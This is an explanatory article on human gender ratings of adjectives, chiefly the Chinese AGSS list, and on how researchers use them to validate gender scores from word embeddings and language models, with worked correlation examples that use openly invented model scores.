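# Human gender ratings of adjectives and how they are used to check gender scores from language models

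## Adjectives, gender and the two kinds of score

A gender rating is the average of people's answers to a questionnaire about how strongly they associate an adjective, such as "cute" or "powerful", with women or with men. A model score is a number that researchers compute for the same adjective from a language model or from the lists of numbers that such models use to represent words. A language model is a program that has learned the patterns of a language from a large body of text. Both the rating and the score place the adjective on a line from female to male. Researchers compare the two to check that a model score measures what they intend, or to see where a model differs from the people whose language it has learned.

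*Great Males and Stubborn Females* (Zhu and Liu, 2020) presents the Adjectives list with Gendered Skewness and Sentiment (AGSS), which gives gender ratings from a questionnaire for 466 Chinese adjectives that can describe a person. On its scale, 1 means that the adjective describes almost only women, 2 women slightly more, 3 both equally, 4 men slightly more and 5 almost only men. *Gender Bias Hidden Behind Chinese Word Embeddings* (Jiao and Luo, 2021) gives five of these ratings, with the words translated into English. The table below pairs each rating with an invented model score, where positive numbers mean a male lean and negative numbers a female one.

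| Adjective | Gender rating in AGSS (1 = female, 5 = male) | Model score (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| powerful | 4.44 | 0.3 |
| vulgar | 3.62 | 0.4 |
| selfless | 3.00 | 0.2 |
| cute | 2.26 | −0.8 |
| decorous | 1.59 | −0.1 |

The two columns use different scales, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless, but their direction, order and spacing can be compared. They mostly agree on direction. "Powerful" and "vulgar" lean male in both, and "cute" and "decorous" lean female. Only "selfless" differs, because the raters scored it as exactly neutral and the model puts it on the male side. The columns agree less well on order, since the model column puts "vulgar" above "powerful" and makes "cute" more female than "decorous". The spacing also differs, with "cute" less than one point from the middle of the raters' scale but far from all the other words in the model column.

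### Stereotypes and the words for traits

Both columns depend on the idea of a stereotype, a generalised belief about the members of a group. *The Multiple Dimensions of Gender Stereotypes* (Hentschel, Heilman and Peus, 2019) defines gender stereotypes as "generalizations about what men and women are like". People usually agree about them to a large extent. Psychologists divide their content into agency (taking charge and being in control), which is stereotypically attributed to men, and communality (attending to others and building relationships), which is stereotypically attributed to women. Problems arise when someone applies the generalisation to a person it does not fit, for instance when deciding whom to promote.

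Male and female raters do not agree on every trait, and averaging their ratings together can hide the differences. Hentschel and colleagues asked 628 people in the United States to describe men, women or themselves on a range of traits. Both male and female raters described women as more communal than men, as is usual, but they differed on agency. The men generally described women as less agentic than men, while the women described women as less assertive than men but just as independent and just as capable of leadership.

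Most measures of gender stereotypes today are based on traits, which are naturally described with adjectives. The broadest evidence comes from university students in 25 countries, about a hundred in each, who judged whether people in their culture associated each of 300 adjectives more with men, more with women, or with neither. Williams, Satterwhite and Best (1999) reanalysed those answers in *Pancultural Gender Stereotypes Revisited*. Their score for an adjective is the percentage of "men" answers after excluding "neither". Averaged over the countries, "adventurous" scored 93 and "strong" 92, while "emotional" scored 12 and "affectionate" 10. "Masculine" scored 96 and "feminine" 8, which suggests roughly where the ends of the scale lie in practice. If an adjective counts as stereotyped only when one sex received at least about twice as many answers as the other, 79 of the 300 were male,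 56 were female, and the other 165 were neither.

Much of the work on gender in language models has used the names of occupations, and Jiao and Luo chose adjectives partly to avoid them. Occupations are ambiguous evidence of stereotypes. Someone who links "nurse" with women may hold a belief about what women are like, or may just know that many women are nurses (registered nurse is one of the three most common jobs for women in the United States). Text is ambiguous in the same way, because many sentences that put "nurse" near "she" accurately describe particular nurses. Adjectives such as "decorous" and "selfless" don't name jobs, so a gender lean in those words is harder to explain as knowledge of the workforce.

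Adjectives are a cleaner test than occupations, but their gender ratings may still partly reflect real differences between women and men. According to social role theory, which Hentschel and colleagues draw on, people infer what women and men are like from the work they see them do, at home and for pay. If that is right, the distribution of jobs also shapes the gender ratings of trait words, though indirectly. Other adjectives describe bodies, and average differences in build may partly explain their ratings. For example, the words that Zhu and Liu found to rate above 4 include Chinese terms for "tall", "burly" and "robust".

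Chinese adjectives also have the advantage of lacking gender endings. In Spanish or Russian, an adjective can change its ending to match a masculine or feminine noun, and a model may treat those endings as information about people. Zhu and Liu attribute the gender lean of a Chinese adjective to its meaning, especially the associations that speakers add to its core sense, such as a woman for a word meaning "pretty" and a man for a word meaning "valiant".

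### Where model scores come from

The oldest of the model scores discussed here are based on word embeddings. A word embedding is a vector, a list of numbers that stands for a word. In one common training method, the program goes through a text, predicts each word from the words around it, and adjusts the numbers to improve its predictions. Words that appear near similar words end up with similar vectors. Jiao and Luo, for example, trained vectors of 300 numbers each on a collection of Chinese news reports containing 375.3 million words and punctuation marks. If journalists write "cute" mostly in sentences about girls and women, that pattern affects the vector for "cute", even though nobody gives the program a definition of the word or any statement about women. Comparing that vector with the vectors for "he" and "she" gives a single number, which is positive if "cute" is closer to "he" and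 negative if it is closer to "she".

This kind of embedding is static, meaning that a word has the same vector in every sentence. "Cold" has the same vector in "a cold man" and "a cold morning", though only the first phrase describes someone's character. In the university lecture slides *Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Kang calls these "type" embeddings, in contrast to the "token" embeddings that newer models compute for each occurrence of a word. Static embeddings are still used in recent work, and *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (November 2026) measured the gender associations of Chinese words using ready-made vectors for 500,000 entries, learned from web pages and Wikipedia.

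A masked language model is trained to predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it, as *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, explains (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). BERT is the most widely used model of this type. Its vector for "cold" depends on the whole sentence, so the vector for a cold man differs from the one for a cold morning. A researcher can also get a gender score from such a model by hiding the pronoun in a sentence that contains the adjective and comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to "he" and "she".

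Chat models are large language models that generate text from left to right and have had further training to follow instructions. Instead of using vectors or probabilities, a researcher can give a chat model the questionnaire and ask it to rate "decorous" from 1 to 5. The reply is on the same scale as the human rating. However, while a static vector summarises which words appeared near a given word in the training text, a chat model's reply also depends on how the researcher phrased the request and what the further training rewarded. A chat model that answers 3 for every adjective may have learned few gender associations, or it may have learned to give neutral answers to questions about gender.

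### Measuring agreement

The usual summary of how well two columns of scores agree is a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely they rise and fall together. Two versions are common. Pearson's correlation, written *r*, works with the scores themselves. Let $x_i$ be the gender rating of word $i$, $y_i$ its model score, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ the averages of the two columns. Then

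$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2\;\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

For each word, the numerator multiplies the rating's difference from the average rating by the model score's difference from the average model score. The product is positive when the word is above both averages or below both, and negative when it is above one and below the other. Dividing by the denominator removes the units, so a scale from 1 to 5 can be compared with one centred on 0.

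Spearman's rank correlation, written *ρ* (rho), throws away the scores and keeps only their order. With $n$ words and no ties, and with $d_i$ as the difference between the two ranks of word $i$,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

This gives the same result as applying Pearson's formula to the ranks. For the five adjectives the average rating is 2.982 and the average invented score is 0, and the working looks like this:

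| Adjective | Rating minus average | Model score minus average | Product | Rank by rating | Rank by model score | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| powerful | 1.458 | 0.3 | 0.437 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| vulgar | 0.638 | 0.4 | 0.255 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| selfless | 0.018 | 0.2 | 0.004 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| cute | −0.722 | −0.8 | 0.578 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| decorous | −1.392 | −0.1 | 0.139 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

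The products add up to 1.413. The squared distances add up to 4.992 for the ratings and 0.94 for the model scores, and the square root of 4.992 × 0.94 is 2.166. Pearson's *r* is therefore 1.413 / 2.166, or 0.65. The squared rank differences add up to 4, so Spearman's *ρ* is 1 − 24/120, or 0.80.

A Pearson correlation of 1 means that the words, plotted as points on a graph, fall exactly on a rising straight line. A correlation of −1 means that they fall exactly on a descending line, and 0 means that there is no straight-line trend, although there may still be a curved relation. A Spearman correlation of 1 means that both sets of scores put the words in the same order, −1 means that the orders are exactly reversed, and 0 means that the ranks show no overall tendency to rise or fall together. Either correlation can be strongly negative even when people and the model agree, simply because positive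 numbers stand for "female" in one column and "male" in the other.

The gap between 0.65 and 0.80 comes largely from "cute". If its model score were −0.2 instead of −0.8, Pearson's correlation would rise to 0.85, while Spearman's would stay at 0.80 because the order of the words would not change. Neither correlation depends on where neutral lies. Subtracting 1 from every model score would make all five adjectives, including "powerful", lean female, but would not change either correlation. A model can therefore have a high correlation with human ratings even if it places nearly every word on the wrong side of neutral.

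Five words are also far too few to support a conclusion. Of the 120 possible orders of five words, eight have a Spearman correlation of at least 0.80 with the human order, so a model that ranked the words at random would reach 0.80 one time in fifteen. With all 466 words in AGSS, a random ranking would almost never reach even 0.40.

### Two uses of the comparison

Suppose a historian wants to know how strongly Chinese adjectives leaned towards one gender in the 1950s. Most readers from that decade can no longer be surveyed, but their newspapers survive, and a researcher could train word vectors on them and compute a gender score for every adjective. Before trusting those scores, the historian would want to test the method on present-day words by comparing its scores with gender ratings from living people. A low correlation would count against the method, because the human ratings are treated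 as the standard.

The other use of the ratings is to study the model itself. For example, a company whose software drafts job references may want to know whether the underlying model associates "decorous" with women more strongly than people do. A low correlation between the model's scores and the human ratings is then a finding about the model, or about the text it was trained on. In *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, Stańczak and Augenstein (2021) reviewed 304 papers and complained that methods for detecting gender bias often lack a baseline to compare scores against. A human baseline, which is a set of human gender ratings used for this comparison, is one way to fill the gap.

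In the first use, a low correlation with human ratings suggests that the scoring method is faulty, while in the second it is taken as a real difference between the model and people. A single paper can move from one use to the other. Jiao and Luo adopt a scoring method that, they note, earlier work had shown to correlate strongly with public judgement of gender stereotypes, which is the first use. They then treat the mismatches they find in Chinese as differences between the embeddings and people's attitudes, which is the second. Both steps can be reasonable, but the correlation alone cannot show whether a mismatch comes from a faulty scoring method or a real difference.

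It also cannot show whether either column records social attitudes. Stańczak and Augenstein describe reporting bias, in which how often writers mention something need not match how often it happens or how common people believe it to be. For example, Zhu and Liu averaged the gender ratings of the adjectives printed each year from 1946 to 2018 in the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper. They found a surge towards male words around the Cultural Revolution, when "great" reached its peak frequency, and they attribute it to the politics of the period and to who controlled the paper. A model trained on those pages would reflect those politics, whatever readers privately thought about women and men.

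The ratings are also hard to interpret. Raters using the AGSS scale judge whom an adjective describes, and a person can answer that "decorous" describes almost only women while believing that women are no more decorous than men, or while disliking the word altogether. An average of 1.59 might reflect what the raters believe, or only what they have heard other people say. It is unclear which of the two scores, if either, records social attitudes.

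## What people are asked when they rate an adjective by gender

The meaning of the 1.59 for "decorous" depends first on what the researchers asked. Raters can take the question "How strongly does this word go with women or with men?" in at least six ways, and a researcher can word it to bring out any one of them. The table shows six such wordings for "emotional", with answers from one invented rater. The first five answers use a scale from 1 (women) to 5 (men), where 3 means no difference. The last uses a scale from 1 (bad) to 5 (good).

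| What the question measures | Wording for "emotional" | Answer (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning association | Is "emotional" a feminine or a masculine word? | 2 |
| Belief about usage | Do people say "emotional" more often of women or of men? | 1 |
| Stereotype knowledge | According to most people, are women or men more emotional? | 1 |
| Endorsement | Do you yourself think women or men are more emotional? | 3 |
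| Prescription | Who should be more emotional than they are now, women or men? | 4 |
| Attitude | Is it good or bad to be emotional? | 4 |

These answers are consistent. The word sounds slightly feminine to this rater, who has mostly heard people use it against women. The rater knows the stereotype but thinks that men feel just as much and hide it, and would like them to hide it less. One person has given the same adjective a 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the same five-point scale, and a researcher could publish any of these as a gender rating.

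Meaning association is a link between the sense of a word and ideas of femininity or masculinity. A belief about usage is an estimate of frequency, such as what share of the people whom speakers call emotional are women. Stereotype knowledge is knowing what people commonly say or think about women and men, whether or not one agrees, and endorsement is believing it. Prescription concerns what women and men should be like. An attitude, in psychology, is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of a trait, as in the table, or of women or men as a group.

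Existing lists differ in what they come closest to measuring. The labels on the AGSS scale refer to whom an adjective describes, which is mainly a matter of usage. The students in the 25-country study reported which adjectives people in their culture associated with each sex, which reflects their knowledge of stereotypes. A word could therefore score differently on the two lists even if the same people rated it for both.

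### "Effeminate" and "pregnant"

An adjective's meaning and its usage are usually associated with the same gender, but sometimes with opposite ones. *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling* (Hoyle et al., 2019) examined the adjectives attached to male and female nouns in 3.5 million digitised books. Only men were described as "effeminate" in those books, although human raters judge the word highly feminine. The word means having qualities that people think of as womanly, but speakers apply it to men, usually as a criticism. On a scale from 1 (female) to 5 (male), raters should therefore place "effeminate" near 1 if asked about its meaning and near 5 if asked about its usage.

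Hoyle and colleagues give "effeminate" as an example of reporting bias. That explanation seems doubtful. The word hardly applies to women, so writers are not neglecting to mention effeminate ones. More likely, the ratings and the book counts measure different things. Similarly, "maternal" is one of the neutral adjectives most typical of male nouns in the same analysis, probably because of phrases like "maternal uncle".

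Vague instructions can make the average rating of a word like "effeminate" misleading. If half the raters judge its meaning and give it a 1, and the other half judge its usage and give it a 5, the average is 3, the same as for "selfless" in AGSS. Researchers have to look at the spread of the ratings as well as the average to tell a neutral word from one that raters judged in two different ways.

"Pregnant" raises a different problem. Its meaning and usage agree, and nearly everyone would put it at the female end, but because of a fact about sex rather than a generalisation about what women are like. Hoyle and colleagues call this gendered use benign. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (Stańczak, 2023) distinguishes lexical gender, which nouns like "father" and "waitress" have by definition, from social gender, which includes roles, norms and expectations. "Pregnant" is closer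 to lexical gender and "decorous" to social gender.

Words like "pregnant" can make a model score look better than it is. In the earlier worked example, the Pearson correlation between the human ratings and the invented model scores for five adjectives was 0.65. Adding "pregnant" with a rating of 1.0 and a model score of −1.0 raises it to 0.80, and raises Spearman's correlation from 0.80 to 0.89. Both increase even though the model's scores for the other five words are unchanged and "pregnant" provides no evidence about stereotypes.

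### Knowing a stereotype and believing it

The best-known argument for separating knowledge of a stereotype from endorsement of it concerns race. In *Stereotypes and Prejudice*, Devine (1989) agreed with other theorists that everyone in a society learns its stereotypes, but disputed their conclusion that this makes prejudice inevitable. Devine argued that children learn stereotypes before they can question them, and form their own beliefs later. They may come to accept or reject a stereotype, but those who reject it still know what it is.

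To test whether this knowledge is shared, Devine asked 40 White American psychology students to list what they knew of the cultural stereotype of Black people, not what they personally believed. The students wrote their answers without a list of traits to prompt them, then filled in a questionnaire on their own racial attitudes. Devine split them at the median questionnaire score into a high-prejudice group of 21 and a low-prejudice group of 19. The two groups' lists did not differ significantly in any category, and two judges could not reliably tell from a list which group the student belonged to.

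With only about 20 people in each group, a difference would have to be roughly 30 percentage points to reach significance. Among the low-prejudice students, 75% listed laziness, compared with 55% of the high-prejudice students, and that gap could be due to chance. But if only prejudiced people knew the stereotype, the high-prejudice students should have listed laziness more often. The study is good evidence that people can describe a stereotype in detail without holding it, and weaker evidence that everyone knows it equally well.

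Devine also argued that the stereotype comes to mind automatically in both groups, and that less prejudiced people then suppress it. In a second experiment, participants were shown words related to the stereotype too briefly to identify them. Those shown more of these words then rated a man in a story as more hostile (7.52 against 6.87 on a scale from 0 to 10), and the effect did not differ significantly with their level of prejudice. *Automatic and controlled activation of stereotypes* (Locke, MacLeod and Walker, 1994) criticised the experimental evidence for this argument on several grounds, and later response-time experiments suggested that automatic responses vary more than Devine's model implies. This dispute matters less for gender ratings, because raters have time to think. However, raters' knowledge of a stereotype can differ from their own beliefs, so the instructions need to specify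 which one to report.

If instructions don't make clear whether people should report a stereotype or their own beliefs, changes in their answers can be misread. In a series of studies, Princeton students picked traits for various groups from a checklist, and many researchers took the changes in their answers over the decades to mean that the stereotype of Black people was fading. But the instructions were ambiguous, and when University of Wisconsin students later reported the stereotype and their own beliefs separately, they still described a consistent, negative stereotype. The Princeton students had probably been reporting their beliefs. Ash, Scott and colleagues (2024) measured both in *Changes and Stagnation in Contemporary Racial Stereotypes*, as Devine and Elliot had recommended, and found that the content of the stereotype had shifted overall. Similarly, if gender ratings of "emotional"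 move towards the middle over twenty years, people may have changed their minds about women while knowing the old stereotype as well as ever.

People may answer gender questionnaires with their considered beliefs even when they are asked for something else. Devine discusses work by Higgins and King, who found that people described themselves and others in traditional terms when gender was in the background, and in more modern terms when it was prominent. Gender is very prominent in a questionnaire that mentions women and men in every item.

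Researchers often ask respondents about other people's views because respondents may not admit to views that make them look bad. But the answers can be the reverse of what respondents themselves think. *Is what's unexpected undesirable?* (Eareckson and Heilman, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary participants. Participant A is biased and thinks that society encourages assertive women too much, so A answers that society sees assertiveness in women as highly desirable. Participant B is passionately unbiased and thinks that society punishes assertive women unfairly, so B answers that society sees it as highly undesirable.

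Averaging makes this harder to notice. In a sample with equal numbers of A and B, the averages for "society's view" and "your own view" could be identical even if every participant gave opposite answers to the two questions. Similar averages therefore do not show that the two wordings measure the same thing. To test that, the researcher has to ask the same people both questions and compare each person's two answers.

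Opinion polls that ask Americans directly about women's and men's traits measure endorsement. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Alice Eagly says that people believe the sexes are similar in competence but different in personality, and that they still credit men with more agency. An adjective about ability might therefore score near neutral on an endorsement question but lean male on a question about what people have traditionally said.

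### What women and men should be like

A person can believe that women are more emotional than men without thinking that they should be. Bosson and colleagues (2022) use the term "gender rules" for beliefs about the traits that people of each gender should and should not display. Psychologists also call the "should" beliefs prescriptive and the "should not" beliefs proscriptive. Bosson and colleagues treat stereotypes, in the narrower sense, as beliefs about what people of each gender are like. According to one theory they discuss, gender rules are stricter for boys and men than for girls and women. If so, an adjective could name a trait that is equally typical of both sexes but less acceptable in one of them.

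Eareckson and Heilman measured the two kinds of belief separately for twenty behaviours, such as taking charge in a group and apologising too often. One sample of 100 Americans rated how expected each behaviour was in a typical woman or a typical man, and another 100 rated how desirable it was. Expectations differed by gender by an average of *d* = 1.27, where *d* is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers, and 0.8 is conventionally large. Desirability differed by an average of only 0.25. Participants rated all ten positive behaviours as desirable in both sexes and all ten negative ones as undesirable in both.

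Crying easily when frustrated had the largest difference in expectedness of the twenty, with a *d* of 2.73, yet participants rated it undesirable in both women and men. A trait can therefore be rated highly typical of women and still be considered undesirable in them. This is probably also true of "weak", "gullible" and "indecisive", which Eareckson and Heilman list as negative feminine stereotypes.

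Earlier studies seem to contradict this, because they found that traits more typical of one sex are also more desirable in that sex. Separating relative from absolute desirability resolves much of the conflict. In American ratings that Prentice and Carranza published in 2002, "friendly" scored 8.30 out of 9 for women and 7.32 for men, and they classed it as a stronger prescription for women. But "friendly" still scored higher for men than "aggressive" (6.98), which they classed as a prescription for men. "Friendly" leans female on this measure, although people want men to be friendly too. Some disagreement remains, though. In the newer study, the more conservative participants found feminine behaviours more desirable in women and masculine ones more desirable in men, while the more liberal participants did not, so an average prescription score depends partly on the politics of the sample.

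Some researchers set two conditions to avoid calling every small difference a rule. *Comparing Prescriptive and Descriptive Gender Stereotypes About Children, Adults, and the Elderly* (Koenig, 2018) required a difference between the sexes of more than 0.40 in *d* and an average rating above 6 (desirable) or below 4 (undesirable) for at least one sex. Few traits pass such a test. *Establishing the content of gender stereotypes across development* (2022) found 85 items that raters considered more desirable for one gender whatever the person's age. Only 12 had a large enough difference, and three of those were rated too close to neutral to count as a "should" or a "should not".

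A prescriptive question can ask for the rater's own view or for society's. *Fear of Backlash Moderates Female Senior Executives' Communion (but Not Agency)* (2021) asked Chinese participants how desirable 49 characteristics were for a woman or for a man in Chinese society. Participants were therefore reporting a norm, and someone who disliked the norm could give the same answer as someone who approved of it.

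Women also differ in how they react to a favourable stereotype. *The Attitude of Work-Oriented and Family-Oriented Chinese Women* (2021) examined reactions to a man who praised a woman as "virtuous", a positive word that people associate with women and a traditional compliment in China. Work-oriented women liked the praise less than family-oriented women did, apparently because it implied duties in the home.

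### Why "attitude rating" is a misleading name

Jiao and Luo describe the AGSS ratings roughly as measures of attitudes, which is harmless in everyday English. In psychology, though, an attitude is an evaluation. A reader told that "decorous" has an attitude rating of 1.59 might conclude that people approve of decorous women, or disapprove of women in general, but the rating is not evidence for either.

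Gender and evaluation are easy to confuse because they overlap. In 1994 Eagly and Mladinic found that, contrary to the accepted view, people see women more positively than men, despite women's apparent disadvantages in society. They called this the "women-are-wonderful effect". According to *Moral Goodness is Gendered* (2026), later work has found the effect on several kinds of measure, including implicit ones, where researchers infer people's evaluations without asking for them (for instance, from how quickly people sort pleasant words together with women). If people attribute more good qualities to women, favourable adjectives will tend to be rated more female, and gender ratings will correlate to some extent with ratings of how pleasant the words are.

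An adjective's gender association overlaps only partly with whether it is positive or negative. Among the stereotypes that Eareckson and Heilman list, "patient" and "warm" are positive and feminine, "ambitious" and "rational" are positive and masculine, "gullible" is negative and feminine, and "arrogant" is negative and masculine. All four combinations are common, so a word's female leaning is a poor guide to whether it is a compliment. The full name of AGSS lists "gendered skewness" and "sentiment" separately.

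Traits can nevertheless change evaluations. *The 'Conceptual Distance Effect' in the Causal Effects Under Experimental Manipulation* (2026) describes an experiment in which 60 people read about social groups with positive or negative traits. They felt more favourable towards the groups with positive traits, and the shift was largest for warmth traits and smallest for competence traits. Warmth is a large part of the female stereotype, which may help to explain why people evaluate women so favourably. If so, the evaluation would be a consequence of the stereotype. Researchers who want to study this connection need to measure the two separately.

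### Rating words and rating people

Many studies of gender stereotypes use adjectives but don't produce gender ratings of them. For example, Hentschel and colleagues had participants describe "men in general" or "women in general" on trait scales, so participants were using adjectives to rate people. In AGSS, raters judge the adjectives themselves.

A researcher can turn ratings of people into a score for each adjective by subtracting the average for men from the average for women. This score still differs from a rating of the word itself, because participants who describe only women or only men don't have to compare the two. Raters using a scale from "women" to "men" do, and the scale may encourage them to choose a side. Subtracting the averages also removes information about how desirable a trait is overall. "Friendly" is about one point more desirable in women than in men, so it would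 score about the same as a trait rated 3 for women and 2 for men, even though friendliness is considered desirable in both and the other trait would be considered undesirable in both.

Raters may also change their standard of comparison. Someone who rates how tall "women in general" are may judge them by a standard for women and give a middling answer. The same person would probably put the word "tall" well towards the male end of a scale. An adjective can also bring different behaviours to mind. Eareckson and Heilman used specific behaviours instead of adjectives because "assertive" could mean taking charge of a group or interrupting people, and because raters may picture different acts when they imagine an aggressive man and an aggressive woman.

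Ratings of people also depend on which people the rater has in mind. When Eareckson and Heilman asked about Asian Americans and Black Americans, participants expected masculine behaviours more of Asian men than of Asian women (3.30 against 2.91 on a seven-point scale). The averages for Black men (3.50) and Black women (3.64) were close. Koenig found that the prescription for girls and women to be communal was much stronger for young adults (a *d* of 1.23) than for toddlers (0.45) or the elderly (0.63). If a questionnaire just says "women", raters have to supply the age and race themselves, and American raters probably imagine a White adult. Word ratings have the same problem, though it is less visible, since a rater who decides that "gentle" goes with women must also be thinking of some women rather than others.

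### Direction and centrality

All the scales described so far measure the direction of a stereotype, that is, which side a trait falls on and how far out. They do not measure how central the trait is to people's idea of the group. Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*, call this second property representativeness, meaning how much of a group's stereotype concerns a given topic, such as warmth or competence. If people think of a group as "smart", "assertive" and "warm", the group is high on both topics, but competence is more central because two of the three words are about it. "Unassertive" would count towards the centrality of competence just as "assertive" does.

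Earlier research that Nicolas and Caliskan describe found this difference in people. Americans rated nurses and doctors similarly high in warmth and competence on numerical scales, but the scales did not measure which trait people thought of first. When they listed characteristics in their own words, they mostly wrote about warmth for nurses and competence for doctors.

Nicolas and Caliskan found the same separation in language models, including the older GPT-3.5, which they asked for the characteristics that American culture associates with many social groups. Direction explained only about 5% of the variation in centrality for warmth and 6% for competence. They also report that warmth was more central to the model's associations with women than with men, while its direction did not differ significantly. This contrast is weaker evidence that the two properties are distinct than the small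 percentages across all the groups, because the difference in direction was large and narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.056).

Two adjectives with the same gender rating can differ greatly in importance. "Decorous" and "affectionate" might both score 1.6, but if people were asked to write down what they think women are like, many might write "affectionate" and hardly anyone "decorous". A rating scale cannot show this difference because the researcher supplies the words, but free lists like those Devine collected can. In those lists, 60% of the students in each group mentioned aggression or toughness, and only 20% to 30% mentioned dirtiness.

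Leaving out "neither" answers, as the 25-country study did, also hides how many raters see any association. Suppose 80 of 100 students link one adjective with women and 20 link it with men. For another adjective, 16 choose women, 4 choose men and 80 choose neither. Without the "neither" answers, 20% of the answers for each adjective are "men".

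## How the ratings are collected

Besides wording the question, researchers who collect gender ratings choose the words, the answer scale, the raters and the rule that turns answers into a number. Any of these choices can change the result. AGSS is a good list to use as an example because Zhu and Liu describe most of the steps in detail and other researchers rely on the ratings. *CORGI-PM* (2023), which presents a collection of Chinese text for detecting and reducing gender bias, treats the AGSS ratings as a "golden standard" when comparing language models.

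### Choosing the words for AGSS

Zhu and Liu took adjectives from two dictionaries. From a general dictionary of modern Chinese, they took 100 adjectives whose definitions contain the phrase "describes a person". They took 2,045 from a classified dictionary of common adjectives, using 16 sections with headings such as character and conduct, looks and figure, and wisdom and talent. Merging the two lists left 1,986 adjectives.

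Many of these words suit things or situations better than people. Six annotators with training in linguistics therefore judged every word, and Zhu and Liu kept it only if all six agreed that it can describe a person's inherent qualities, rather than something like an action. That left 556 adjectives, or 28% of the merged list. Requiring all six to agree keeps out unsuitable words, but probably also excludes some that people do use about each other.

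In the last filtering step, Zhu and Liu kept only the adjectives that also appear in a sentiment lexicon from Dalian University of Technology, because they wanted to compare each word's gender rating with its emotional tone. The lexicon records whether a word is positive or negative and how strong a feeling it expresses. This step removed another 90 words. Of the remaining 466, the lexicon labels 244 as positive, 157 as negative, 62 as neutral and 3 as both positive and negative. AGSS is therefore not a random sample of Chinese adjectives, and an average over the whole list may not apply to Chinese adjectives in general.

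### The AGSS questionnaire and its raters

Every participant rated all 466 adjectives on a scale from 1 (almost only women) to 5 (almost only men). These labels concern usage, but Zhu and Liu define a word's "gendered skewness" as how well its meaning matches men or women. The definition and the scale could therefore give opposite ratings for a word like "effeminate".

Zhu and Liu distributed 113 questionnaires through an online survey platform and 2 on paper, and offered each participant 10 yuan. They included two test questions to catch people who were not answering seriously and discarded any questionnaire finished in under 600 seconds. These checks removed 7 of the 115 questionnaires and left 108.

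The 600-second minimum is lenient, as it works out to about 1.3 seconds to read, consider and rate each of the 466 adjectives. A participant could rate the first half carefully, click 3 for the rest and still take long enough. The test questions might catch such a person, but there were only two.

Of the 108 raters, 48 were men and 60 were women. Fifty-six were aged 30 or under and 52 were older, with only nine in their thirties. Zhu and Liu report no other information about them, so it is unclear how well they represent Chinese speakers in education, region or occupation.

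Jiao and Luo describe the raters as 116 "gender-balanced respondents", but Zhu and Liu distributed 115 questionnaires and kept 108. Those came from 60 women and 48 men, which is only roughly balanced. Jiao and Luo also write that six linguists selected the 466 adjectives, but the linguists agreed on 556, and the sentiment lexicon determined which 466 remained. These errors do not change the ratings, but 108 is the correct number of raters for estimating how precise the ratings are.

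### From answers to averages

The gender rating of an adjective in AGSS is a plain average. If $r_{ij}$ is the answer that rater $j$ gave for adjective $i$, the rating is

$$g_i = \frac{1}{108}\sum_{j=1}^{108} r_{ij}$$

Each rater counts equally, so the 60 women have slightly more influence than the 48 men. Because the answers are whole numbers, the possible ratings are 1/108, or about 0.009, apart. A rating is exactly 3 only if the 108 answers add up to 324, so changing one answer would move it off 3. Nine adjectives have this rating, including the words for "selfless", "friendly", "cautious" and "muddle-headed".

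Jiao and Luo count those nine as totally neutral, 304 adjectives as above 3 and 153 as below it. These counts make the list look more lopsided than it is, because a word rated 3.01 counts as male even though it is practically as neutral as "selfless". The average rating across all the words is 3.11, only slightly towards the male end. Zhu and Liu list just 31 adjectives rated below 2 and 34 rated above 4, together about one word in seven.

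The positive words at the female end mostly concern looks ("pretty", "slender", "charming") or quiet virtue ("virtuous", "demure"). Zhu and Liu note that the positive words at the male end emphasise physical strength. Most do, but the group also includes words for "refined", "scholarly" and "gentle in manner", which many English speakers would not expect there. The AGSS ratings are for the Chinese words, so it would be risky to test an English model by applying them to English translations.

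Men and women gave nearly the same average rating over the whole list, 3.12 and 3.11, and the difference was not significant. This is limited evidence of agreement, because the test compared the raters' overall averages (it has 106 degrees of freedom, which is 108 people minus two groups). If women rated male words as more male than men did, and female words as more female, these differences would cancel and the averages would still match. The standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from their average, was 0.87 for both sexes. This suggests that neither sex gave more extreme answers, though they could still disagree about particular words.

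Age made a small but significant difference. Raters aged 30 or under averaged 3.08, and older raters 3.14 (*p* = 0.02). Zhu and Liu conclude that younger people see adjectives as more gender-neutral. The spread of the ratings is better evidence for this than the averages. The standard deviation was 0.79 for the younger raters and 0.94 for the older ones, so the younger raters' answers stayed closer to the middle. The averages alone don't establish the conclusion, because a move towards neutral should raise the ratings of female words as well as lower those of male ones.

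Negative adjectives were rated slightly more male than positive ones, with averages of 3.22 and 3.07. Ratings of positive words were also more spread out, and these words make up most of those at both ends of the scale. Zhu and Liu suggest that people describe women in kinder terms because formal language tends to flatter the weaker group. The ratings are equally consistent with the women-are-wonderful effect, in which people think better of women. Words rated more male also tended to express stronger feelings, but the correlation was weak (0.12).

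### The Adjective Check List

Gender ratings of English adjectives began with a personality test, the Adjective Check List, in which people tick which of 300 adjectives describe themselves or someone else. In 1975, Williams and Bennett used it to define the stereotypes of men and women, with 50 male and 50 female college students as judges.

Williams and Bennett counted an adjective as stereotyped if enough of the men and enough of the women agreed on it. When they required at least 75% of each group to agree, they found 33 male adjectives and 30 female ones. When they lowered the requirement to 60%, they found 98 and 83. The number of stereotyped adjectives, out of 300, therefore rose from 63 to 181 because of the cut-off alone. They also scored each stereotype on the test's usual scales as if it were a person. Both scored as highly abnormal, the male one more so.

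The 25-country study, which is the subject of *Measuring sex stereotypes* (Williams and Best, 1990), used the same 300 adjectives. The students, half of them women in each country, chose between men, women and neither for each adjective. If $m$ students chose men and $f$ chose women, the score is

$$M\% = 100 \times \frac{m}{m+f}$$

An adjective that scores 67 or more belongs to the male stereotype, and one that scores 33 or less belongs to the female stereotype.

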